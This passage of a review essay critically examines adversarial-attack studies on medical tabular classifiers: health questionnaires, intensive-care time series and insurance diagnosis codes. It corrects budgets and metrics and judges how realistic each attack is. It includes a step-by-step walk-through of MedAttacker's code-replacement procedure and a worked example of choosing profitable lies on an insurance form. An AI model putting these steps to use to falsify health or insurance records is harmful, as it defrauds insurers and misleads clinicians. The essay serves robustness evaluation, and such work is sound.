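On the breast cancer records, all five attacks altered more than 80 per cent of the features. Against logistic regression, the attacks that limit the largest change to any one feature moved records a Euclidean distance of about 1.49. On one of the transformers, PGD's distance was 2.11 and BIM's was 0.34, which the team attributes to PGD's way of searching. But the standard budget of 0.3 per feature allows a distance of at most 0.3 × √30, or 1.64, across the 30 features, so PGD's 2.11 can't come from that budget. The benchmark's appendix lists budgets of 1 for PGD and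 0.1 for BIM on this model, which would explain much of the gap.

DeepFool and C&W usually keep altered records close to the normal pattern of the data, but on the breast cancer records, 67 to 93 per cent of their altered records exceeded the Mahalanobis cut-off for outliers. The team suggests this is because the data are tightly clustered. Another likely reason is that measurements of cell nuclei, such as radius, perimeter and area, depend on one another, so an attack that changes them separately soon produces an unusual combination. "Outlier" may be too strong a word, because the team's formula measures distance from the original record, and a record can move far from its original values and still resemble another patient's.

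In the breast cancer data, a poorly tuned attack also made one transformer look far more robust than it was. BIM's success rate against the model fell from about 35 per cent to nearly zero as the budget grew. A perfect attack could never do worse with a larger budget, because every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed. When the team cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the success rate stayed high.

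To compare attacks, the team combined the four measures into one score with a harmonic mean, chosen so that a poor result on any measure would show. They judged DeepFool the best balance of success and subtlety. However, low values are good on all four measures, and a harmonic mean is pulled towards the lowest value, so one good result can hide three bad ones. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.17, whereas the ordinary average is 0.69. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the ranking.

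### What a change costs and what it earns

Kireev and colleagues argue that evasion in this kind of data should be measured by what a change costs the attacker, not by how subtle it is. Early work on evasion took this approach before image research made distance the standard. In their example of a fraud detector, nobody can say whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, is "imperceptible". Subtlety also matters little to a fraudster, who will raise the payment to $2,000 if that doesn't trigger the detector, however visible the change.

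Their cost function c(x,x′) gives the price of turning the record x into x′. It is zero only if nothing changes. It can add up over several features, and it can differ by direction, so that claiming to have given up smoking needn't cost the same as claiming to have started. An attacker with budget ε looks for a feasible record that flips the prediction and satisfies:

c(x,x′) ≤ ε

This treats every success as equally valuable. Kireev and colleagues therefore add the gain g(x′), which is what the attacker earns if the altered record succeeds. The attack is worth making if the gain minus the cost reaches some margin τ:

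g(x′) − c(x,x′) ≥ τ

If every successful version of a record earns the same amount, this is equivalent to giving each person their own budget of g − τ.

The invented insurance questionnaire shows the difference. The 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 145 had a total of 0.1, just above the cut-off. Suppose being classed as "standard risk" would save this applicant $900, and they value the risk of losing the cover later at $400 for a false smoking answer and $100 for understating their blood pressure by 15 points. Either lie would change the prediction to "standard risk". With a budget of $250, only the blood pressure lie is within budget. With no fixed budget but a required margin of $600, the blood pressure lie is still the only one worth telling, because it leaves $800 while the smoking lie leaves $500.

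A 68-year-old with the same answers has a total of 0.5. Lying about blood pressure lowers it only to 0.2, so this applicant needs to lie about smoking, which lowers it to −0.1. That lie isn't worth telling for a saving of $900, but it is on a larger policy that saves $1,200, where it leaves $800. With a fixed budget of $250, the insurer would count this applicant as safe in both cases and overlook the policies on which it could lose the most.

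The costs of altering features are hard to estimate. Kireev and colleagues expect financially motivated attackers to know their own costs. The defender needs only a lower bound, because a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher ones. This approach works for a billing company, but it is harder to apply to a patient who hides heavy drinking out of embarrassment, whose costs and gains are not financial.

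Subtlety still matters when someone checks the records. Kireev and colleagues would account for it by subtracting the expected loss due to detection from the gain. If nobody reads the questionnaires, that loss is close to zero and an obvious lie works as well as a subtle one. The measures of He and colleagues become relevant again in a clinic where a nurse goes through the answers with the patient.

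### Records that contradict themselves

The cost and distance of a change don't matter if the altered record can't exist. Person A is 1.75 m tall and weighs 95 kg, which gives a BMI of 31. If an attack lowers the BMI to 28 but leaves the height and weight alone, the three values contradict each other. To remove the contradiction, the attacker also has to lower the weight to about 86 kg, which means changing two features instead of one. Other contradictions include a diastolic pressure above the systolic, or a patient who has "never smoked" but smokes 20 cigarettes a day.

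A form's designer knows which values each feature may take, but the rules that connect features are often unwritten. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts these rules from the data. Its software looks for combinations of statements that are almost never all true of the same pair of records. In a medical dataset, one such rule might be that if two patients are the same height, the heavier can't have the lower BMI. The software allows violations of up to 1 per cent, so that a few typing errors don't eliminate a useful rule.

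The attack has two stages. The first is a version of PGD that keeps integer features as integers, chooses only valid categories, and changes each numerical feature by at most a thirtieth of its range, which is a ninth of the usual limit in *TabAttackBench*. An optional extension repeats the attack with the least useful features held fixed, so that fewer features change. In the second stage, a logic solver adjusts up to half of the features until the record satisfies all the rules. This adjustment can undo the attack, so the team counts a feasible success only if the final record satisfies the rules and the model still misclassifies it.

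None of the three datasets used to test CaFA is medical. On one of them, about phishing websites, ordinary PGD fooled a neural network on 100 per cent of records, but only 0.3 per cent of the altered records also satisfied the rules. The best version of CaFA did both on 67.0 per cent of records. Even before the solver was applied, the extension that changes fewer features raised the share of altered records that satisfied the rules from 19.4 to 49.6 per cent.

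Rules derived from data can wrongly reject real records or accept impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure the first problem by completeness, the share of untouched test records that satisfy every rule, and the second by soundness, the share of deliberately broken records that the rules reject. On data about bank customers, their preferred set of 5,000 rules had a completeness of 88.3 per cent and a soundness of 75.1 per cent. A set of 3.5 million rules rejected every broken record but accepted only 14.4 per cent of the real ones.

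Even some of the rules that the team used as ground truth only describe patterns in the data, such as the rule that all students are single and no older than 35. In medicine, such rules could exclude real patients. For example, a dataset with no male breast cancer patients would support the rule that men don't get breast cancer, and an experiment that enforced this rule would wrongly treat the records of men who do get it as impossible.

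### Do constraints make a model safer?

According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that constraints on the data make models harder to attack. Sheatsley's team used a type of rule that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Each rule lists one value for every feature, and a record must match at least one of those values. Their attacks had a feasible success rate of at most 60.0 per cent on the phishing data, while CaFA reached 87.6 per cent with the same type of rule and data.

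The comparison is inexact because Sheatsley's team had not published their code and the two teams grouped continuous values differently. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt one of the earlier attacks, it achieved 32.4 per cent instead of 60.0. But ordinary PGD reached 67.1 per cent in the new set-up after tuning, so 20 points of CaFA's advantage come from a better attack. This supports the view that the danger is greater than the earlier attacks suggested.

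A rule can only remove options from an attacker, so the disagreement is about how much constraints hinder attacks. Accurate rules hinder a good attack considerably, but loose ones barely do. On the bank data, the Valiant rules caught just 7.9 per cent of deliberately broken records, which leaves an attacker a great deal of freedom. When Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced a weak set of their own rules with a much better one on the same data, CaFA's feasible success rate fell from about 78 to about 30 per cent.

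All these percentages count an infeasible record as a failure, but in practice it fails only if a person or a program rejects it. If a clinic's software accepts a height of 1.75 m, a weight of 95 kg and a BMI of 28, the attack can still work, even though that height and weight give a BMI of 31. Satisfying the rules also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can produce the record. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to rebuild 11 real phishing websites to match the altered records, and evaded the detector with up to about 55 per cent of them. Using the extracted rules gave no better results than simply changing few features.

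### Whether an altered record looks like a patient

A record can obey every known rule and still contain an unusual combination of values. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) measure directly how unusual the combination is in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. One of their three datasets contains 83,978 intensive-care patients, of whom 7,915 died. The models predict death from 74 features, and a domain expert judged that an attacker could change 45 of them.

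Five features depend on others. One of them, BMI, is calculated with a formula. For the other four, which include the highest and lowest values of an invasive blood pressure measurement on the first day, the team trained models on unaltered records to predict each feature from the rest. During an attack, these predictions replace the dependent values so that they fit the altered record. This method needs no written rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the values are consistent. For example, separate predictions could put the lowest pressure above the highest.

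The team attacked only records that both the target model and the attacker's substitute classified correctly, which were 69 per cent of the intensive-care test set. From these they drew 1,000 records, half deaths and half survivals, although fewer than one patient in ten had died. Two attacks that query the target repeatedly succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of the records. The boundary attack needed an average of between about 900 and 3,500 queries per record, depending on the model, and HopSkipJump needed about 120,000. No patient could submit that many forms, so these success rates are more relevant to a defender testing their own model than to an outside attacker.

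Attacks through a substitute needed only one query but succeeded less often. In one case, the altered records fooled the substitute 87.8 per cent of the time, and 45.4 per cent of those successes also fooled the target, for an overall success rate of 39.9 per cent. All three figures are valid success rates, but only the last measures the attack's overall success against the target.

Itzhakev and colleagues measured coherence by training two anomaly detectors on unaltered records. An isolation forest flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, while an autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each record and flags those with a large reconstruction error. They trained the detectors separately for each class, because a dying patient's record with a few improved values may look normal among all patients but odd among survivors. In the intensive-care data, the autoencoder flagged 3.8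 per cent of unaltered records, compared with between 60 and 90 per cent of the successful altered records for two of the five substitute attacks. Some records looked anomalous even though they had moved only a short Euclidean distance.

The consistency measure counts an altered record as anomalous if any feature's SHAP value, which is its contribution to the model's prediction, falls outside the range found in unaltered records. For the boundary attack on the intensive-care data, 83.9 per cent of successful altered records were anomalous with one type of boosted trees, but only 10.5 per cent with a random forest. The measure depends heavily on the model, so a low figure on one model is no evidence that the same attack would go unnoticed on another.

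Itzhakev and colleagues calculated these measures only for successful attacks. This is reasonable for judging the altered records, but it can distort comparisons of how large or subtle the changes are. An attack that works only on patients close to the decision boundary will have a small average change because the average excludes the patients on whom it failed.

### What a success rate needs beside it

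To interpret a reported success rate, a reader needs to know:

- which records the researchers attacked, and how many of them the model already got wrong;
- whether any wrong prediction counted, or only the class that the attacker wanted;
- what the attacker knew about the model, and how many queries they made;
- which features the attacker could change;
- the budget, with its units and any rescaling of the features;
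- which rules an altered record had to satisfy, and whether breaking them counted as failure;
- which attack the researchers used, with what settings, and whether they tried stronger ones.

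## Experiments on survey answers and single-visit measurements

Most published attacks on medical classifiers target images. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 studies of how well health-care models withstand disturbances of any kind. About 90 per cent of the adversarial attacks it found were on deep networks trained on images, and none were on simpler models such as decision trees or logistic regression. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* likewise reports that few cardiovascular studies test their models in adversarial settings. Experiments on questionnaires and single sets of measurements are therefore few, and most borrow their attacks from image research.

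### A questionnaire that predicts death

The test closest to an ordinary health questionnaire is in a preprint by Liu (2025), *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*. Liu attacks a copy of AdaptiveFS, a system that chooses each question based on the answers so far. One neural network learns by trial and error which question to ask next, and a second predicts whether the person will die within four years. The system asks at most eight questions, and 4.2 on average.

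The answers come from the National Health Interview Survey, a US population survey. Liu trained the system on records from 2005 to 2009 and tested it on records from 2010 and 2011, using 182,630 records in total. The 50 features include age, sex, BMI, self-rated health, smoking, difficulty in walking a quarter of a mile, and past diagnoses such as diabetes. Of the people surveyed, 4.5 per cent had died within four years.

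Liu randomly picked 1,000 test records that the system had classified correctly and ran six white-box attacks on them, each with seven budgets between 0.1 and 2.0. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool, C&W and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. The success rate is the share of these records that the system misclassified after the attack.

| Attack | Lowest success rate | Average over all budgets | Highest success rate |
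|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.36% | 33.06% | 57.35% |
| BIM | 21.84% | 40.16% | 66.64% |
| PGD | 23.20% | 44.63% | 71.76% |
| DeepFool | 27.90% | 48.80% | 79.10% |
| C&W | 27.76% | 53.89% | 85.16% |
| AutoAttack | 36.52% | 64.70% | 91.09% |

The preprint's main result is the range in the middle column, about 33 to 65 per cent, but the first column is more useful. Liu reports that success rose steadily with the budget, so the lowest rates belong to a budget of 0.1. A defender should assume that the attacker uses the best method available, so the relevant figure at that budget is 36.52 per cent. The system classified 89 per cent of people correctly before any attack, which implies a robust accuracy of about 56 per cent.

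### What the budgets allow

Liu rescaled every feature to run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 2.0 covers the whole range and would let an attacker change a recorded age from 18 to 85. An attacker could even replace all of someone's answers with those of a real person in the other class. A perfect attack would therefore work almost every time on any model, and FGSM's 57.35 per cent reflects the weakness of FGSM rather than any strength in the questionnaire. Averages that include this budget don't describe any realistic attacker. Liu accepts that a clinic would probably notice changes this large and says they serve to test the worst case.

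The smallest budget, 0.1, is realistic for some features. On Liu's scales, it equals 1.5 BMI units or just over three years of age, and people do misstate their weight by that much. But many of the 50 features are yes/no answers. If "no" to having smoked 100 cigarettes is −1 and "yes" is 1, a budget of 0.1 allows a change from −1 to −0.9, which isn't a possible answer. Only the largest budget allows a change from "no" to "yes".

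Multiple-choice answers are harder still to change. Self-rated health occupies several columns, one for each answer, so switching between two answers moves two columns by 2 each. That is a Euclidean distance of 2.83, which exceeds the largest budget for DeepFool and C&W, the two attacks that Liu limited only by Euclidean distance. The success rates at small budgets therefore depend partly on fractional answers. An insurer or clinic would need to know how many of the attacks still worked after rounding to permitted answers, but Liu doesn't report this.

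It is also puzzling that BIM succeeded less often than DeepFool and C&W, because it had more freedom at every budget. BIM only had to limit the change to each feature, while the other two had to limit the Euclidean distance of the whole change. Any change within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 also moves each feature by no more than 0.1. BIM may have been poorly tuned. It took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the budget, so a feature could reach its limit only if every step went the same way. If poor tuning is the cause, the questionnaire classifier is easier to fool than the BIM figures suggest. Alternatively, DeepFool and C&W may have exceeded their budgets, which would make their success rates too high.

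Liu reports an average Euclidean distance of 0.905, about half what FGSM should produce by altering four answers. FGSM usually moves every feature it can by the full budget, so altering four should give a distance of twice the budget. The seven budgets average 0.89, which would make the average distance about 1.8. The reported figure is roughly what FGSM would produce by moving a single feature. Features already at the end of their range can't move further, and corrections for plausibility may have undone some changes, but the preprint doesn't show how much either affected the distance.

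### Mostly false alarms

Liu reports success for all 1,000 records together, although people who want to look healthy and people who want to look ill need opposite changes. Out of every 1,000 people, about 45 died and the system classified 890 correctly, so even if it identified every death, deaths would make up only 5 per cent of its correct predictions. If the test years resemble the rest of the data, at least about 950 of the attacked records therefore belonged to survivors whom the system had correctly called low risk.

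Nearly every success in this experiment therefore changed a low-risk person's classification to "high risk". Someone applying for life insurance wants the opposite change, and the pooled rates are almost useless for estimating their chances of achieving it. The results are more relevant to a person who wants to appear ill, for instance to qualify for a benefit.

The system's accuracy of 89 per cent is lower than the 95.5 per cent it would get by predicting that everyone survives. It still has some use, because its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen person who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor, was 0.86, where guessing would score 0.5. Only 4.5 per cent of people died, so missed deaths account for at most 4.5 of the 11 percentage points of error, and the remaining 6.5 or more are survivors whom it wrongly called high risk. Because the system flags people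 so readily, many others probably fall just below its threshold, and they would be the easiest to push over it.

### The rules for plausible answers

Liu wrote 247 rules to keep the altered records medically plausible. If a record broke a rule, a program looked for the nearest values that satisfied it. For example, the program would reset a pregnant man to "not pregnant". In the preprint, Liu claims a 97.6 per cent success rate in generating plausible records, but this figure is the share of configurations (41 of 42) that passed the first check, on whether values were within bounds. Each configuration is one attack at one budget and covers 1,000 records. Only 35 configurations kept the expected correlations between features, and 40 satisfied all the rules after repair. None of these figures gives the share of individual records that were plausible.

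Some of the rules could not have had any effect, because they apply to measurements that are not among the 50 features. One requires people with diabetes to have raised glucose, and another sets an upper limit on systolic blood pressure. That limit is 140 for anyone under 60, which would exclude many real patients with hypertension.

Other repairs leave changes that would work only on an unsupervised web form. In one of Liu's examples, an attack lowers a 25-year-old's BMI from 35 to 18, and the program corrects it to 22.5. For someone 1.75 m tall, that is still a loss of 38 kg. The resulting record is plausible for a real person, but a nurse who weighed this one would see that it was false. The attacks could also alter age and sex, which an applicant can't do when they have to show identification.

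Liu concludes that models of tabular medical data are more vulnerable than image models, citing success rates of 15 to 25 per cent that the preprint attributes to Finlayson and colleagues. The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because that team's image experiments reduced accuracy to zero with white-box access. Liu's experiments do show that small numerical changes to this system's inputs can reverse a large minority of its correct predictions, but how often a false answer would do so is unknown.

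### Predicting long COVID

Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, use attacks to simulate measurement noise rather than dishonest patients. They followed 1,006 adults who had been hospitalised in Moscow with COVID-19 and interviewed them by telephone about six months after discharge. By then, 53.9 per cent of the women and 39.1 per cent of the men had post-COVID condition, often called long COVID.

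The team trained separate models for women and men on age, smoking and existing illnesses, then tested each on both sexes. They attacked one model, a neural network that represents the features and their interactions as a graph, using FGSM with a budget of 0.1 and PGD with a budget of 0.3. The figures below are AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Unaltered records | After PGD | After FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
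| Women | Women | 0.582 | 0.536 | 0.466 |
| Women | Men | 0.587 | 0.524 | 0.504 |
| Men | Men | 0.592 | 0.550 | 0.525 |
| Men | Women | 0.596 | 0.535 | 0.515 |

The graph network predicted poorly even on unaltered records, so it had little accuracy to lose. The other models did worse on those records, with AUCs of 0.536 to 0.569 for logistic regression, 0.514 to 0.543 for decision trees, 0.496 to 0.532 for random forests, and 0.487 to 0.510 for support vector machines. Krivonosov and colleagues write in their abstract that all the models were sensitive to altered inputs, but they report attack results only for the graph network.

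The attacks were probably much weaker than they could have been. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.2 from its starting point and never used its full budget. It could still move features twice as far as FGSM could, yet it did less damage. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which is what scrambling the records at random would produce. A strong attack would have pushed it well below 0.5, because raising the scores of people who stay well and lowering those of people who fall ill starts to reverse the ranking, and a complete reversal gives an AUC of zero.

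The results are also a poor measure of how well the model handles noise. The model uses no laboratory values, although Krivonosov and colleagues describe the changes as mimicking errors in laboratory measurement. Age is its only continuous feature, and 0.1 on the standardised scale is roughly a year and a half, an unlikely mistake in a hospital record. The other features are yes/no items such as asthma or diabetes. A realistic error in these is a missing diagnosis, which changes a yes to a no, while an attack with a budget of 0.1 makes only a tenth of that change. FGSM also chooses its changes to push the prediction in the same direction, whereas ordinary errors partly cancel out, so a model could fail this test and still perform well on data with ordinary mistakes.

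The largest drop in AUC was for the network trained and tested on women, from 0.582 to 0.466 under FGSM. This is not enough to conclude that predictions for women are more fragile. The team split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, and the AUC after this attack varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.122, which is larger than the drop itself. The team treats even the differences between the sexes on unaltered records only as a source of hypotheses.

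### Intensive-care patients who died

An earlier experiment avoids two of the weaknesses in Liu's. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked models that predict whether intensive-care patients will survive. They altered only the records of patients who had died and whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, so every successful attack changed a prediction from death to survival. They also counted an attack as a failure if the altered record broke any of 30 rules connecting the features.

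Their attack has two stages. The first is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls and recalculates any feature that depends on others, to keep the record consistent. If that fails, a slower evolutionary search tries many altered records, keeps the most promising and varies them further. Altered records had to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from the original.

Before the attack, five neural networks of different designs identified between 72.3 and 79.7 per cent of the deaths. Afterwards, TabNet identified 5.3 per cent and the other four between 45.9 and 63.8 per cent. Among patients first classified correctly, the attack succeeded about 93 per cent of the time against TabNet and 18 to 39 per cent of the time against the others. TabNet had the highest accuracy on unaltered records, so a hospital choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model most vulnerable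 to the attack.

The results depended as much on the attack as on the model. An older version of PGD that also respected the rules lowered accuracy by no more than 3.7 percentage points on any of the five networks. A developer who tested only with that attack would have judged all five safe, including TabNet.

The experiment is better read as a stress test than as a prediction of fraud, because it is hard to think of anyone who would gain by making a dying patient look likely to survive. Other researchers have also used the dataset for stress tests. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), for example, uses it in attacks on large pretrained models.

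### When the attacker sees only the decision

Liu, like Simonetto and colleagues, gave attackers access to the model's gradient, but a patient filling in a form would at most see the model's decision. The method of Kazoom and colleagues is closer to the patient's situation because it searches for the decision boundary using only predicted classes. It succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time on every model and dataset they tried, including language models trained to classify records. An earlier black-box attack they cite succeeded 32 to 86 per cent of the time on credit-card approvals, depending on the model.

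None of their five datasets is medical. They cover credit-card approvals, types of forest, survivors of the *Titanic*, a balance scale and finished games of noughts and crosses. A high success rate is easy to misread on the last two, because altering an input can change its true class. The weights and their distances from the centre determine which way a scale tips. If an attack moves a weight and the model changes its prediction from left to right, the scale may now really tip right, and the model is correct. The winner of a game of noughts and crosses likewise depends only on the board. The researchers could have excluded these cases, since the true class can be calculated in both datasets.

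Some of the models were also so inaccurate that fooling them proves little. Before the team trained it for the task, the language model RoBERTa predicted survival on the *Titanic* with an accuracy of 29.63 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin, and the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time. After training, its accuracy was 75.42 per cent and the attack still succeeded every time, which is better evidence that the attack works.

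The attack took between 3 and 10 iterations on average, with 10 as the maximum. Each iteration may submit several records, so it can involve more than one query. In the final stage, the attack moves features back towards their true values. Kazoom and colleagues put the upper limit on queries for this stage at the number of features times the number of attempts per feature. With ten attempts each, that is 80 queries for a form with eight questions and 500 for one with 50. Someone could make 80 queries on a free online risk calculator, but an applicant who gets one decision from an insurer would need a calculator that uses the same rule as the insurer.

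### Changing whole answers

The attack most like a false answer on a form comes from Sardar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-aware adversarial defense with explainable AI for adversarial robustness in AI model*. They write each record as text, such as "age: 35 occupation: Sales", and have a language model classify it. The attacker replaces one complete value with another, so fractional answers can't occur. Public statistics must also show that the new value commonly appears alongside the rest of the record. The attacker sees the predicted class and the model's confidence, and may submit at most 500 altered records.

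The team tested this on census data and on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. They mainly studied models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one patient. They found that the noise made the models rely less on the most important features and more on administrative and demographic details. An attacker who knew which details had gained influence could alter those, and this consistently worked better than standard attacks.

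Such administrative details have little to do with how ill a patient is, so altering them is unlikely to change the true class, and a flipped prediction is more clearly an error. But patients seldom control these fields in a hospital's records, so the attack fits a clerk or an outsider with database access better than it fits a patient who lies about smoking.

Researchers can test a model that uses a short questionnaire by trying every change to one or two answers, without a sophisticated attack. The post-COVID models use age and 14 yes/no items. Changing one item at a time gives 14 altered records per patient, and changing two gives another 91. Krivonosov and colleagues didn't run these 105 records through a model for each of the 1,006 patients, which would have taken about 106,000 predictions and shown exactly how many patients one or two false answers would reclassify.

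An adaptive questionnaire takes more care to test, because a false answer can change the questions that follow. Someone who denies ever having smoked might never be asked about emphysema, and so wouldn't need to lie about it. Liu points out that an early mistake in choosing questions can affect the rest of the interview, but the FGSM attack in the preprint changes only the answers to a fixed set of questions. If all eight questions were yes/no, there would be at most 256 paths through the questionnaire. A tester could follow every path and find the fewest lies that would change each person's result.

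## Experiments on diagnosis codes and clinical time series

A questionnaire captures one day's answers, while hospital and insurance records cover months or years. Researchers have trained models on these records to predict outcomes such as heart failure or death in intensive care. An attacker who wants to alter such a record has far more entries to choose from than in a questionnaire, but usually less control over them.

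### How a history becomes input

In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues describe each patient in insurance claims data as a chronological sequence of irregularly spaced visits, each with an unordered set of codes. For example, a patient might have {hypertension, low back pain} in March, {chronic bronchitis} in June and {hypertension, chest pain} in July. Swapping the March and July visits changes the model's input, but listing chest pain before hypertension doesn't. Intensive-care measurements can instead form a grid with a row for each vital sign or laboratory test and a column for each hour.

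Changing one entry in a sequence of diagnosis codes or a clinical time series differs from changing one survey answer. A smoker who answers "no" on a survey may remove the only mention of smoking, but deleting hypertension from the March visit leaves the July entry as evidence of the condition. Timing also matters, because a model may give a recent entry more weight than an old one. In a time series, a value that is normal on its own can look odd beside its neighbours, as a systolic pressure of 110 does in the series 145, 146, 110, 144. The smallest possible change to a diagnosis is to add, delete or replace a whole code, whereas a blood pressure can change by one point.

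### Sensitive measurements in intensive care

*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attack on medical time series. The team used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care data. About 11 per cent of the patients had died. Each record contained six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests over 48 hours, or 912 numbers, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their model, which had an AUC of 0.91, was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward.

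The attacker had white-box access and looked for the altered record that minimised this sum:

(score for the current class − score for the wanted class) + λ × (total size of all changes)

At each step, the attacker follows the gradient and then sets any change smaller than λ to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer but bigger changes. The team tried several values of λ for each patient and kept the record with the lowest √(m² + 2p²), where m is the largest single change and p is the share of entries changed. By this measure, changing 3 per cent of entries by up to 0.15 (a score of 0.156) is better than changing 10 per cent by up to 0.10 (0.173).

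The team attacked only records that the model had classified correctly. Among patients predicted to survive, the attack changed more than half of the predictions to death by altering 27 numbers, about 3 per cent of the entries, by at most 0.15 each. If heart rates in the data range from 40 to 140, that limit allows a change of 15 beats per minute. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder, probably because the team trained the model on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, so it predicted death readily. Its precision of 41 per cent and recall of 81 per cent imply that it wrongly predicted death for about one survivor in seven, and many other survivors were probably just below the threshold for predicting death.

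Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians where a wrong entry would do the most damage, rather than to imitate a fraudster, so they scored each measurement by how often and how far the attack changed it. Blood sodium and carbon dioxide ranked highest when the attack changed the prediction from survival to death, and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked highest when it changed the prediction from death to survival. Body temperature ranked near the bottom in both directions. The attack also changed measurements from recent hours more than earlier ones.

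The scores may be a poor guide to the effects of real measurement errors. Laboratories usually test a patient's blood only a few times a day, and the team filled the missing hours with the patient's average. The attack could change sodium only at hour 44, but an error in a real blood test would also shift the average and so change all the filled-in hours. In the team's sample patients, raising sodium between hours 38 and 44 pushed the prediction towards survival and raising it at hour 48 pushed it towards death, a pattern that one faulty test could hardly produce.

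### From measurements to codes

A year later, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) introduced LAVA in *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*. LAVA identifies which entries matter by combining the model's sensitivity to each entry with its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the history contributes to the prediction. It aims to change as few entries as possible and to avoid detection.

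LAVA lowered the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08. AUPR is high when a model finds most true cases with few false alarms. Random guessing gives an AUPR about equal to the share of patients who have the condition, so 0.08 would be no better than guessing if 8 per cent had it. AUPR summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can't be converted into an attack success rate.

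In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) compared their black-box attack of the same name with LAVA. Both attacks targeted RETAIN, a recurrent network with attention. LAVA succeeded on 12.34 per cent of patients in heart failure data, 10.85 per cent in kidney disease data and 11.39 per cent in dementia data. MedAttacker succeeded on 8.98, 8.84 and 14.68 per cent, respectively.

A perfect white-box attack would never do worse than a black-box one, because the attacker could ignore the gradient. A plausible explanation for the white-box attack's loss is that gradients predict the effect of small changes, and replacing a code is a large change. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that the small dementia dataset made the gradients inaccurate. This is less plausible because the attacker uses the gradient of the trained model, which is exact regardless of how much data the model was trained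 on.

### MedAttacker step by step

MedAttacker needs the model's numerical score but not its weights. Suppose a patient has three visits and a final score of 0.60, and the threshold is 0.5.

1. **Score the visits.** The attacker submits the first visit alone, then the first two, then all three. A visit's contribution is the rise in the score when it joins the history. If the score goes from 0.10 with no visits to 0.20, 0.55 and 0.60, the contributions are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.05.
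2. **Score the codes.** The attacker removes each code in turn from the full history and notes how far the score falls. Suppose the second visit has two codes, and removing them lowers the score by 0.12 and 0.04.
3. **Choose a position.** The attacker converts the contributions into probabilities, here 20, 70 and 10 per cent, and draws a visit at random. They draw a code within that visit in the same way, here with probabilities of 75 and 25 per cent.
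4. **Replace the code.** The attacker tries up to ten codes from the same category and keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the right direction. If the best replacement lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.49, the prediction flips.
5. **Continue and learn.** If the prediction hasn't flipped, the attacker chooses another position, up to a maximum number of changes. Over repeated attempts, positions where replacements worked well become more likely.

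The random draws let the attacker find combinations that a fixed order would miss, but they also add queries. For a patient with 20 visits of four codes each, the first two steps take about 100 queries, and each replacement can take ten more. A billing office that sees only approvals and denials couldn't follow this procedure.

### What five changes achieved

The claims came from a health information company. The test sets contained 1,848 patients for heart failure, 1,686 for kidney disease and 1,431 for dementia, and a quarter of the patients in each dataset were positive cases. Patients averaged about 40 visits, with between four and five codes per visit. Besides RETAIN, the target models were SAnD, which is a transformer, and HiTANet, which makes particular use of the timing of visits.

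The attacker could replace at most five codes. The preprint also limits the attacker to 20 visits per patient, about half the average history. In the conference version, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2022) instead describe 20 as the maximum number of visits per patient in the test set. Five codes are about 3 per cent of the codes in an average heart failure history, but about 6 per cent of those in a history with 20 visits.

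| Dataset | HiTANet | RETAIN | SAnD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.05% | 8.98% | 3.46% | 11.83% |
| Kidney disease | 21.89% | 8.84% | 12.93% | 14.55% |
| Dementia | 26.83% | 14.68% | 4.40% | 15.30% |

These success rates are shares of the whole test set, so each equals the drop in accuracy in percentage points. They would be higher if calculated only for patients the model classified correctly before the attack. They also combine changes from high to low risk with changes from low to high, so they don't show how often someone could hide a high risk.

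Replacing codes at random succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time, so the choice of codes matters a great deal. The details of MedAttacker matter less, since PWWS, an attack designed for text, beat it in three of the nine combinations. The average success rate of PWWS ranged from 10.52 to 14.91 per cent across the datasets. Ye and colleagues also removed parts of MedAttacker one at a time. Success fell most when the attack chose replacement codes without comparing scores, dropping from 23.05 to 18.02 per cent against HiTANet on heart failure.

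Allowing 15 replacements instead of five raised that rate to 30.52 per cent. Keeping the limit at five but giving the attacker access to 40 visits raised it to 31.33 per cent, so a wider choice of positions helped the attacker about as much as tripling the number of changes allowed.

### Same category, different meaning

The replacement codes have to come from the same category so that the record still looks reasonable. In the example that Ye and colleagues present, three replacements lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33:

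| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
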